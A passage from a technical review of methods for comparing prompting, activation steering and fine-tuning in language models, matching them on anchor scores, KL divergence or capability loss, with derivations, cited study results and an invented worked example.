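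The larger difficulty is that a prompt may affect the model's output only where it is relevant. "Prefer certain payments to gambles" has little bearing on a sentence about medieval castles, while a steering vector changes the activations whatever the subject. The prompt's KL on neutral text could therefore stay near zero however strongly it is worded. No prompt would then reach a budget of 0.05 nats, and a steering coefficient low enough to match the prompt might have no visible effect on caution. This selectivity is an advantage of prompting, so matching shouldn't remove it from the comparison. When a prompt is this selective, it is better to match on an anchor measure and report off-target KL as an outcome.

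### Why equal vector lengths give unequal KL

A short derivation shows how KL depends on the steering coefficient. Suppose steering adds δᵢ to the logit of token *i*, whose original probability is *pᵢ*. Each probability is then multiplied by e^δᵢ and rescaled, and the KL formula becomes

KL(original ‖ steered) = ln(Σ *pᵢ* e^δᵢ) − Σ *pᵢ*δᵢ.

When the changes are small, the first term is approximately the average of the δᵢ plus half their variance, with each token weighted by its original probability. The second term subtracts the average, which leaves

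KL ≈ ½ Var(δ).

Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero KL divergence, because the change has no variance and leaves the probabilities the same. In the two-option example, steering raises one logit by 0.847 relative to the other. The variance of the change is 0.25 × 0.847², and half of that is 0.090 nats, close to the exact KL divergences of 0.087 and 0.082 in the two directions.

For a small push *cv*, each logit changes in proportion to *c*, at a rate that depends on the direction *v*. The variance is therefore *c*² times a number that depends only on *v*, the model and the text. Writing κ for the average KL over the scored texts gives

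κ ≈ ½*c*²*v*ᵀ*Fv*,

which is the formula Luo and colleagues use to justify matching on KL instead of vector length. The matrix *F* is the Fisher information. It describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a small push in any direction, and *v*ᵀ*Fv* is the sensitivity to a push along *v*. Giving all vectors the same length does nothing to equalise this sensitivity.

Suppose two vectors have length 1, with sensitivities of 4 and 0.01. At a coefficient of 0.2, the first produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats and the second 0.0002. The second would need a coefficient 20 times as large to produce the same divergence as the first.

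In real models, sensitivity varies even more between directions. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured it at several layers of GPT-2 Small and found that the most sensitive direction was around ten million times as sensitive as the least sensitive one. Most of the sensitivity lay in a subspace with between 2% and 17% of the activation's 768 dimensions.

Few researchers would steer along such extreme directions, but the vectors they do use also differ in how much KL they produce at a given length. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, directions that are good at detecting truthfulness took a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the mean-difference vector did to reach the same KL. Since KL grows with the square of the push, the mean-difference vector would produce about 1.7 to 2.3 times as much KL at equal length. Models still differ when the push is scaled to the activations.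 A push of 1% of the activation norm in Gemma-3-12B produced about as much KL as a push of 10% in the LLaMA and Qwen models.

The same derivation applies to the other mechanisms when their effects are small. Scaling a LoRA update by *m* changes the logits roughly in proportion to *m*, so KL grows with *m*². Amplifying a system prompt by *k* multiplies its logit difference from the default prompt by 1 + *k*, so KL grows with (1 + *k*)². In each case, the shift in the trait's log-odds grows in proportion to the strength, and therefore to the square root of KL. Entesari and colleagues point out that the approximation holds only for small effects, and that the true KL can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Researchers can use the formula to guess a starting strength, but they have to measure the final KL directly.

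*FishBack* (2026) also uses the Fisher geometry to choose steering directions. It computes the push that changes a concept by a set amount while moving the output probabilities as little as possible. It tests three changes in verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and adjusts every method until the concept reaches the same probability. On GPT-2 Small, the median off-target KL of existing steering methods was then 1.4 to 6.5 times that of *FishBack*. Replacing the Fisher geometry with ordinary distance, while keeping the rest of the procedure the same, raised off-target KL by a factor of 1.3, so the geometry accounts for only part of the larger gaps. At the deepest layers tested in two 8-billion-parameter models, it gave no significant advantage.

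In *FishBack*, "off-target" refers to the other tokens the model could produce at the same position, not to unrelated text, so its off-target values aren't comparable with KL on neutral sentences. Entesari and colleagues instead use the Fisher term as a penalty while they search for steering vectors that raise a reward. Their method had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task.

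### Two protocols for matching on KL

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects a concept also steers best. They compared 14 directions, ranging from a good detector to the mean-difference vector, and held the side effect constant so that no direction could appear to steer better just by disturbing the model more.

They measured the side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, using only the next token after each sentence. For each model and concept, they set the KL budget to the value the mean-difference vector produced at one moderate strength. These budgets were between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. They steered with each direction at six strengths and interpolated to estimate its effect at the budget. Because the effect grows with the square root of KL, they interpolated on that scale. For example, one strength might produce a KL of 0.001 nats and shift the trait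 by 0.30, while the next produces 0.004 nats and shifts it by 0.62. A budget of 0.00225 nats is halfway between the two KL values on the square-root scale, so the estimated shift would be 0.46.

At equal KL, the best detector of truthfulness shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean-difference vector did. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean-difference vector by 27% to 56%, but when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering, the gain disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. They also read their curves at KL budgets from a quarter to four times the original. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction remained closer to the mean-difference vector than the best truthfulness detectors were.

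Measuring KL divergence on only the next token takes little compute, but like a single-letter anchor, it can't distinguish one-token steering from full steering at the same coefficient. Both get the same value, however much their later tokens differ.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, used larger budgets to compare eight ways of learning sparse features, including sparse autoencoders. Their own method, S2S, trains the features at each layer to predict those at the next. They steered eight language models towards and away from positive sentiment, and towards truthful answers.

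Before seeing any test scores, they set KL budgets of 0.01, 0.05 (the main budget) and 0.10 nats per token. For every method, task, steering direction and random seed, they measured KL on fixed development texts over a range of strengths. They widened the range until it covered the budgets or the model became numerically unstable, then interpolated on the logarithm of the strength. At the main budget, S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 model-task combinations, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant in 12. The ranking was the same at the other two budgets.

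The table shows how far each budget would allow a model to shift from a 50/50 split between two options. One of the budgets comes from Luo and colleagues' audit of steering vectors.

| Protocol | Text scored | KL budget in nats | Equivalent change from 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Next token after neutral sentences | 0.0013–0.0028 | 53/47 to 54/46 |
| Kaneko and colleagues | Tokens in development texts for the task | 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 | 57/43, 65/35 and 71/29 |
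| Luo and colleagues | 16 tokens after neutral prompts | 0.09–0.11 | 70/30 to 72/28 |

For the middle row, Kaneko and colleagues calibrated on text from the same tasks they later tested, so their KL budget includes some of the intended change in sentiment or truthfulness and doesn't measure off-target KL. Matching on this budget is a reasonable way to compare how efficiently methods use a given change in output, but it doesn't equalise side effects on unrelated text.

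They measured the steering KL from each method's own unsteered version rather than from the original language model, because converting activations into sparse features and back changes the output even without steering. For S2S, this conversion at a single layer produced an average KL of 0.048 nats, almost as much as the main steering budget. Two methods with equal steering KL could therefore be at different distances from the original model.

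Both protocols compare one kind of steering with another. Using KL to match steering with prompting and fine-tuning is an extension that neither experiment tests. For the risk-aversion example, it could work as follows:

1. Put neutral questions to the original model with a default system prompt, and keep the first 50 tokens of each answer.
2. Score those same tokens with the steered model, the fine-tuned model and the prompted model. The first two keep the default prompt, and the third has the cautious prompt in its place.
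3. Average KL(original ‖ changed) over the tokens, and repeat at several strengths.
4. Choose a budget that all three mechanisms can reach, interpolate to find the settings, and freeze them.
5. Check the KL on new neutral questions, then measure risk aversion and the other outcomes.

The KL budget has to be a target, not just an upper limit. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) chooses from a list the largest steering strength that keeps the next-token KL below a threshold. This limits disturbance, but two methods can both stay below the threshold and still have very different KL divergences.

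### The objection from reward optimisation

The main objection to matching on KL comes from research on reward models, which score responses by predicted human preference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared two ways of using a reward model to get better responses. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights. Reinforcement learning updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised against smaller models trained to imitate it.

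Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* to reach a similar improvement in the gold score. For best-of-*n*, they calculated the KL of a whole response as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 6 nats for choosing from 1,000 responses and about 10 for choosing from 60,000. Later proofs, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reviews, showed that the formula gives an upper limit, not the exact value, so best-of-*n* may use even less KL than they assumed.

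The gap arises because best-of-*n* only selects among responses that the original model produces, whereas each reinforcement learning update starts from the previously updated model. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of these updates, and some of that growth may be unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a change can raise KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. They conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal scores on the smaller reward model, which is a form of anchor matching.

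The same problem would affect a comparison of prompting, steering and fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on cautious lottery choices may also learn to give shorter answers or to begin them differently. These changes add to its KL divergence from the original model, so at equal KL the fine-tuned model could show less caution than a steered model that keeps its usual style.

Later work supports the objection. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes the KL of reinforcement learning as much higher than that of best-of-*n*. But reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a higher KL than other methods. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and found that reinforcement learning produced a lower KL at similar performance on the new task. The KL that accompanies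 a given change in behaviour therefore depends on the particular fine-tuning method.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that a KL budget limits how much any method can raise the average true reward. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a budget of *K* nats per response, the gain is at most σ√(2*K*), which is one standard deviation for 0.5 nats and two for 2 nats. The amount of preference data used to train the reward model sets a second limit, so a larger KL budget eventually stops helping. Their experiments closely matched the predicted pattern, both for best-of-*n* and for a method that reweights responses by their reward. But KL gives only an upper limit on the gain, so a badly chosen change can use the whole budget without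 raising the true reward.

### KL as a budget for disturbance

The best reply to Gao and colleagues is that KL can be useful without measuring optimisation or trait strength. A researcher can use KL to limit how far each method shifts the model's output distribution, then compare how much of the trait each method produces within that limit. The comparison then measures the differences in efficiency that make KL a poor measure of optimisation.

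Sadeghi and Becker, for example, steered three models towards saying that they didn't know the answer to factual questions. Among questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the mean-difference vector raised the share of "don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same off-target KL raised it by only 7, 9 and 1. The mean-difference vector produced much more of the intended behaviour for the same side effect, so off-target KL can serve as a budget for side effects but not as a measure of trait strength.

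Matching by KL assumes that equal KL means roughly equal disturbance to the model. The best evidence comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained dozens of models and measured how much each one forgot of its earlier abilities. They computed KL(original ‖ trained) on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, forgetting followed the same curve against KL for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models, it explained 71%.

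They also tested the idea by changing the training examples. In the image experiment, they worked out which correct labels would move the model least in KL, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the distance moved matters more than the training algorithm. But it supports matching all three mechanisms on neutral text only indirectly, because the study included no prompts or steering vectors and measured KL on the task the models were learning.

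Sadeghi and Becker warn that equal KL on neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disruption of a particular task. Kaneko and colleagues add that it doesn't guarantee equally specific changes in meaning. Two interventions might have the same KL divergence on encyclopaedia sentences, but one might mostly affect the choice between synonyms and the other the choice between digits. Only the second would be likely to do much harm on GSM8K, which is a reason to measure accuracy as well.

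Average KL divergence also doesn't show how the change is distributed across tokens. An intervention with a KL of 0.05 nats at every token has the same average as one with 5 nats at one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere. But the second could take a token that the original model was almost certain to produce and cut its probability to about 0.7%. If that token is a digit in a calculation or the word "not" in a piece of advice, the whole answer may be wrong. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* uses the median over positions, which would be zero for the second intervention. Researchers who match on average KL should therefore also report a high percentile, such as the KL that only 1% of tokens exceed, and the largest single value.

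## Matching by equal capability cost

An intervention that makes a model more cautious may also make it worse at its tasks. Researchers can adjust the strength of prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning until each causes the same loss of capability, then compare how much more cautious each one makes the model.

### Equal losses and loss budgets

In an equal-loss design, the researcher adjusts each mechanism until it lowers capability by the same amount, such as two percentage points on GSM8K, and then compares the trait shifts. In a budget design, the researcher sets a maximum capability loss and, for each mechanism, uses the setting that produces the largest trait shift without exceeding that loss.

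A limit on capability loss suits a developer who can tolerate a certain loss and wants as much caution as possible within it. But like an upper limit on KL, it doesn't ensure that the mechanisms are matched. With a limit of three points, one mechanism might lose 2.8 points at its chosen setting and another only 0.3, because the second mechanism's next stronger setting would lose 3.5.

Equal loss is hard to establish because accuracy is a noisy measure. Suppose a steered model answers 1,500 questions. It misses 90 that the original model got right and gets 60 right that the original missed, so its accuracy is 2 percentage points lower. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 0.4 to 3.6 points. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that cross-entropy rises with the square of a small steering coefficient. If accuracy falls in the same way, the coefficient that lowers accuracy by 2 points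 could be anywhere from about 0.75 to more than 2 times the chosen one. The trait shift is roughly proportional to the coefficient, so a noisy loss measurement can produce a large error in the trait comparison.

### A budget on several benchmarks

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied the budget design to activation steering. The study tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj steered each behaviour up and down, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

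The budget protects three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). A steering coefficient is acceptable if

min LCB₉₅(Δ*Aₖ*) ≥ −ε.

Here Δ*Aₖ* is the change in accuracy on benchmark *k*, LCB₉₅ is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, and the minimum is over the three benchmarks. The budget ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The steered model in the example above has a measured loss of only 2 points, but it would fail the 3-point budget because the interval extends to a loss of 3.6 points.

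Raj first chose the layer using only the size of the steering effect, not the benchmarks. Raj then tested coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and kept the one with the largest trait shift among those that met the constraint. If none was both useful and acceptable, Raj chose zero, meaning no steering. Raj then froze the setting and tested it on new questions. To pass, it had to produce a trait shift reliably above zero and meet the constraint again on all three benchmarks.

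| Loss budget | Nonzero settings chosen, out of 56 | Passed both tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The average trait shift over all the distinct nonzero settings was nearly the same on the questions used for selection (12.5 percentage points) and on the new ones (12.4). At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their trait shift, but only nine met the capability constraint again.

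The other 15 settings may have failed without doing serious damage. With 1,500 questions, an intervention with no net effect on accuracy still fails a 1-point budget if it switches more than about 4% of answers between correct and incorrect. Raj acknowledges that the strict budget may reject settings because of sampling error. Choosing the strongest acceptable setting adds to the problem because it favours settings that passed by luck.

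Losses on benchmarks outside the budget were larger. At the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, so each question counted for 1.6 points, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 conditions. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopaedia text, rose by an average of 6.6%, meaning that the model predicted the text less well. The increase was generally greater where the push was larger relative to the residual stream.

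A likely reason for the gap is that the three protected benchmarks only require the model to choose between given answers, while GSM8K requires it to write out its working. Steering acts on every token of that working, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Written answers can also fail to end, which multiple-choice tests can't detect. In 12 of Raj's 288 sets of three answers (steered down, unsteered and steered up), at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens.

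The protected benchmark closest to the limit also varied by model. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and frequently HellaSwag for the other three models. A researcher who equalised MMLU accuracy alone could therefore accept settings with quite different losses on other benchmarks. Raj did not test prompts or fine-tuned models, but researchers could use the same rule to choose a prompt wording or the scale of a LoRA update.

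### Output-quality floors

Open-ended questions usually have no answer key, so researchers often ask a judge model to score the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. They can set a floor, such as a mean coherence of 75, and use the strongest setting that stays above it. Like a loss budget, the choice of floor can determine which mechanism appears to produce more of the trait.

*Steer Like the LLM* shows this by comparing trait scores at two coherence levels, a fixed level of 80 and the average coherence of the prompted model's own answers. The paper calls the trait score at the second level TA@c_p (trait alignment at prompting's coherence). The second comparison is an equal-loss design because steering is allowed to reduce coherence exactly as much as the prompt does.

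To find the matching setting, the program searches coefficients between 0 and 10. It tests the midpoint, then moves to the upper half of the range if the answers are more coherent than the target and to the lower half otherwise. It repeats this until the range is very narrow or it reaches a step limit, then interpolates between the nearest coherence levels above and below the target.

The table gives average scores for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Prompt steering replacement (PSR) learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations and sets a separate strength for each token. S-PSR acts at one layer and A-PSR at all layers.

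| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, coherence 80 | Llama-3.1-8B, prompt's coherence | Qwen2.5-7B, coherence 80 | Qwen2.5-7B, prompt's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 49.8 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| S-PSR | 98.8 | 74.7 | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| A-PSR | 99.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | – | 95.7 | – | 71.6 |

At equal coherence, the mean-difference vector in Qwen has less than half the prompt's trait score. With a coherence floor of 80, the vector scores higher than the prompt, 74.8 to 71.6. But the steered models' trait scores are lower in the matched columns, which implies that the prompted answers were more coherent than 80 and that the floor lets steering reduce coherence more than the prompt did. S-PSR also loses its lead over the prompt at equal coherence, while A-PSR keeps a small lead in Llama and a larger one in Qwen.

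Coherence is an incomplete measure of capability. Under the judge's instructions, a completely incorrect answer can still score 100, so a model could lose much of its mathematical ability without falling below the floor. The instructions also describe an answer that scores 100 as free of hallucinations. Hallucination is one of the three traits, so an intervention that successfully increases it may lower the coherence score that the researchers hold equal.

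### Efficacy–cost curves for 23 methods

A curve of trait strength against capability cost avoids choosing a single floor or budget. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the broadest set of such curves. Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers two prompting methods, LoRA, full supervised fine-tuning and 19 methods that act on activations. They tested all 23 on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts like those in AxBench for every method except supervised fine-tuning.

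SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is concept expression, which a judge model scores from 0 to 2, as in AxBench. Three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The remaining 11 measure side effects:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency, scored in the same way;
- accuracy on MMLU, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions;
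- truthfulness;
- two measures of social bias;
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

For each side effect, Yang and colleagues subtract the changed model's score from the original's, reversing the sign where a lower score is better, and divide by the width of the scale. The composite cost is the simple average of the 11 results. A fall in relevance from 1.9 to 1.5 counts as 0.20, and a 4-point fall in MMLU accuracy counts as 0.04. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.24/11, or about 0.02. Serious damage to one ability can therefore have little effect on the composite. For example, a 30-point loss in mathematics alone would add less than 0.03.

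Most of the adjustable methods were tested at 14 strengths, each giving one point on a graph of composite cost against concept expression. A reader can compare two methods' curves at equal cost or equal concept expression. In general, stronger expression came with greater side effects, and vectors computed directly from activations had worse trade-offs than trained interventions.

On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method at an equal or lower composite cost. A-PSR, the method that beat prompting at equal coherence, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, at composite costs of 0.11 and 0.12. It also beat prompting on AxBench's composite score, which leaves out most of the side effects included in the composite cost.

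This result doesn't establish that prompting always reduces capability less than the alternatives. Prompting, LoRA and supervised fine-tuning each have a single setting, so they appear as points instead of curves. A-PSR reached stronger concept expression than the main prompt did, and the graph can't show how much capability would have been lost with a prompt strong enough to match it.

How the prompt compares with other methods doesn't depend much on how the side effects are weighted. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method, including LoRA and supervised fine-tuning, had both stronger expression and smaller weighted side effects than the prompt. When all sets of weights were equally likely, none did in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one. When the draws put most of the weight on a few side effects, the figures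 fell to 89% and 92%. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore have reason to prefer another method.

### LoRA and supervised fine-tuning in SteerScope

Yang and colleagues show the composite costs of LoRA and supervised fine-tuning only in graphs, but their language tests include exact figures for two of the side effects. The table shows changes from the original model on English instructions, with scores from 0 to 2. For the "generated prompt", the main prompting method above, a language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept. The "fixed prompt" is a standard one-sentence instruction to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense.

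| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

On the larger model, LoRA and supervised fine-tuning both produced less of the concept than the generated prompt and lost more relevance. On the smaller model, both produced more of the concept than the prompt, but LoRA lost nearly three times as much relevance and supervised fine-tuning about six times as much.

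The figures for supervised fine-tuning are the least reliable. Yang and colleagues ran it on only 20 concepts to save computing time, and the language tests could use just 13 of these on the smaller model and 15 on the larger one. The other methods in the table have 50 concepts. A few unusually easy or difficult concepts could noticeably change the fine-tuning averages.

Two pairs of methods are nearly matched on capability loss. On the larger model, LoRA and A-PSR lost similar amounts of relevance (0.19 and 0.20) and fluency (0.105 and 0.104), but A-PSR gained 1.41 in concept expression and LoRA only 0.82. On the smaller model, LoRA and the fixed prompt both lost 0.30 in relevance, while LoRA gained 1.08 in concept expression and the prompt 0.77. These are the closest comparisons of mechanisms at equal capability loss in SteerScope's published figures. They cover only two of the 11 side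 effects and one LoRA configuration per model, so they don't show that steering beats LoRA in general.

The first match also fails outside English. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the average relevance loss was 0.27 for A-PSR and 0.51 for LoRA. Two versions that lose the same amount of capability for English-speaking users could therefore lose very different amounts for others.

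How much capability is lost through prompting also depends on the prompt. On the larger model, the fixed prompt expressed the concept more strongly than the generated one but reduced relevance over ten times as much. A-PSR expressed the concept about as strongly as the fixed prompt and reduced relevance less than half as much, but its answers were less fluent.

The amount of training data also matters, and a LoRA model that looks inefficient may have had too little. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, LoRA on the larger model improved the AxBench-style score by 0.09, compared with 0.32 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.91 for A-PSR and 1.06 for the generated prompt, which needs no training examples. On the smaller model, the results of supervised fine-tuning also varied more than those of any other method depending on which 24 examples it received.

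Some weak interventions improved MMLU accuracy on the smaller model, and reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If accuracy rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, the loss is zero both without steering and at the strength where accuracy returns to its starting level. Matching by equal loss then needs a rule for choosing between these two strengths.

### When a prompt costs almost nothing

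If prompting causes no measurable loss of capability, the mechanisms may have no common loss to match. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a description such as "be funny", finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish suitable answers from unsuitable ones, and sets the features' strengths.

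The study tested 14 styles of behaviour on 171 MMLU questions, with the model reasoning in writing before it answered. A judge model scored each answer's behaviour and coherence out of 5.

| Model and condition | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no intervention | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
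| Llama 70B, no intervention | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Prompting didn't reduce accuracy on either model, while Auto Steer reduced it by 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger. Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy loss would require weakening Auto Steer until it no longer measurably reduced accuracy, and at that strength it might have little effect on behaviour.

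But the prompts also changed the behaviour less. On the larger model, the average behaviour score rose by 0.02 with a prompt and by 0.48 with Auto Steer. A prompt that hardly changes the model would probably reduce its capability only slightly. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength and point out that a weaker setting might preserve more accuracy. Their results therefore don't show which mechanism reduces capability more for the same change in behaviour.

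The default strength also had very uneven effects across traits. On the smaller model, steering towards concise answers left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards educational answers reduced it to 24.7%, about chance level for four options. Some of this loss may come from formatting, because a response without the required answer tag counted as wrong. An average loss over several traits can therefore combine a nearly harmless intervention with one that greatly reduces accuracy.

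Strengthening the prompt is one way to give prompting and steering a common capability loss. Dong and colleagues' amplified prompts reduced mathematical accuracy, so amplified prompting can have its own capability-loss curve. But making a prompt harmful just to match steering would discard its main advantage. If the unamplified prompt already produces enough of the trait, the comparison should match the methods on an anchor measure and report capability loss as a result, as it should for a prompt with almost no off-target KL.

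### What equal accuracy can hide

A benchmark can detect damage only to the abilities it tests. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) explains one way steering can harm some tasks more than others. It studies steering inside attention, which compares the current token's query vector with each earlier token's key vector and gives more weight to tokens that match more closely. Adding λ*r* to the query changes the score of token *j* by λ(*r* · *kⱼ*)/√*d*, where *kⱼ* is the token's key and *d* is the dimension of these vectors.

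Steering changes some attention scores more than others, and only these differences matter because, as with logits, adding the same amount to every score would have no effect. The uneven changes move attention away from the few tokens that matter most. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally receive 80% of the attention. The paper's method removes the part of the steering vector that draws attention away from these tokens. This made the loss in general performance five to seven times smaller and kept over 95% of the steering effect, so much of the loss was not needed to produce the behaviour.

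Two interventions with the same MMLU loss could differ greatly when the model has to find one clause in a long contract, because the contract contains many more details to lose track of than a short exam question. SteerScope's rankings also varied with the choice of benchmark. On the larger model, the methods ranked similarly on most side effects, but refusal of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

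Equal accuracy can hide different amounts of change, even on a single benchmark. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) steered Gemma-2-2B with sparse-autoencoder features that tend to be active when the model answers correctly. The goal was to raise accuracy rather than to induce a trait, but the paper compares steering with fine-tuning at almost the same accuracy. The unmodified model scored 52.2% on MMLU.

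| | CorrSteer | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Answers that went from right to wrong | 182 | 1,108 |
| Answers that went from wrong to right | 697 | 1,616 |
| Total changed | 879 | 2,724 |
| Net gain in correct answers | 515 | 508 |

The net gains are nearly identical, but fine-tuning changed three times as many answers as CorrSteer and turned six times as many correct answers wrong. Cho and colleagues' side effect ratio, the share of changed answers that became wrong, was 0.21 for CorrSteer and 0.41 for fine-tuning. The counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so both methods may have changed more answers in total.

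Steering sometimes spoils more correct answers than fine-tuning does. A mean-difference vector did well on MMLU, where it spoiled 186 correct answers and corrected 515 wrong ones. On GSM8K, however, it spoiled 722 and corrected none, while fine-tuning spoiled 213 and corrected 116.

The same problem can affect a match on capability loss. Suppose two risk-averse versions of a model each lose 2 points on 1,000 mathematics questions. The steered version spoils 25 of the original model's correct answers and corrects 5 wrong ones, while the fine-tuned version spoils 120 and corrects 100. A user who relied on the original model's correct answers would notice far more new errors in the fine-tuned version. Raj's rule would partly reflect this difference, because more changed answers widen the confidence interval. The interval's lower end would be about −3.1 points for the steered version and −4.9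 for the fine-tuned one. Both versions would still pass a 5-point budget, so researchers should report the number of spoiled and corrected answers as well as the net loss.

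## Why the three criteria can rank the mechanisms differently

The same three versions of a model can rank differently depending on whether the researcher matches them on an anchor measure, KL divergence or capability loss, even if every measurement is accurate.

### One set of curves, three rankings

Suppose a researcher wants to know how far risk aversion carries over from gambles to investment choices. The anchor is a caution score from 0 to 100, and the outcome is the rise in the share of safe investments, in percentage points. Let *d* be the strength of each intervention, scaled so that *d* = 1 shifts the anchor by 20 points. The measurements, all invented, give these curves:

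| | Anchor shift | KL (nats per token) | Capability loss (points) | Choice shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 20*d* | 0.10*d*² | 0.5*d* | 6*d* |
| Steering | 20*d* | 0.05*d*² | 2*d* | 5*d* |
| Fine-tuning | 20*d* | 0.20*d*² | 1*d* | 8*d* |

To match on an anchor shift of 20, the researcher sets *d* to 1 for all three mechanisms. The choice shifts are then 6, 5 and 8 points.

To match the mechanisms at a KL of 0.10 nats, the researcher divides 0.10 by each KL coefficient and takes the square root. This gives *d* = √(0.10/0.10) = 1 for prompting, √(0.10/0.05) = 1.41 for steering and √(0.10/0.20) = 0.71 for fine-tuning. The choice shifts are then 6 for prompting, 5 × 1.41 = 7.1 for steering and 8 × 0.71 = 5.7 for fine-tuning.

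To match the mechanisms at a capability loss of 1 point, the researcher needs *d* = 1/0.5 = 2 for prompting, 1/2 = 0.5 for steering and 1 for fine-tuning. The choice shifts are then 12 for prompting, 2.5 for steering and 8 for fine-tuning.

| Matched on | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning | Order, largest choice shift first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor shift of 20 | 6 | 5 | 8 | Fine-tuning, prompting, steering |
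| KL of 0.10 nats | 6 | 7.1 | 5.7 | Steering, prompting, fine-tuning |
| Loss of 1 point | 12 | 2.5 | 8 | Prompting, fine-tuning, steering |

Each mechanism ranks first under one of the three criteria because a choice shift equals the amount of caution a mechanism produces (the anchor shift) multiplied by the effect of each point of caution on choices. The effect per point is 0.30 for prompting, 0.25 for steering and 0.40 for fine-tuning under all three criteria. Matching on the anchor fixes the anchor shift at 20 points, so only the effect per point can change the order. Matching on capability loss lets the anchor shift vary, to 40 points for prompting, 10 for steering and 20 for fine-tuning. Prompting then ranks first with a choice shift of 12 points (40 × 0.30) because it produces twice as much caution as fine-tuning, although each point has less effect on choices.

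### The question each ranking answers

Matching on the anchor shows which mechanism shifts choices most when each produces the same amount of the trait. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether caution learned from examples spreads to new decisions more than caution requested in a prompt. When matched this way, the fine-tuned model has twice the KL and twice the capability loss of the prompted one, so its larger choice shift may come partly from other changes to the model.

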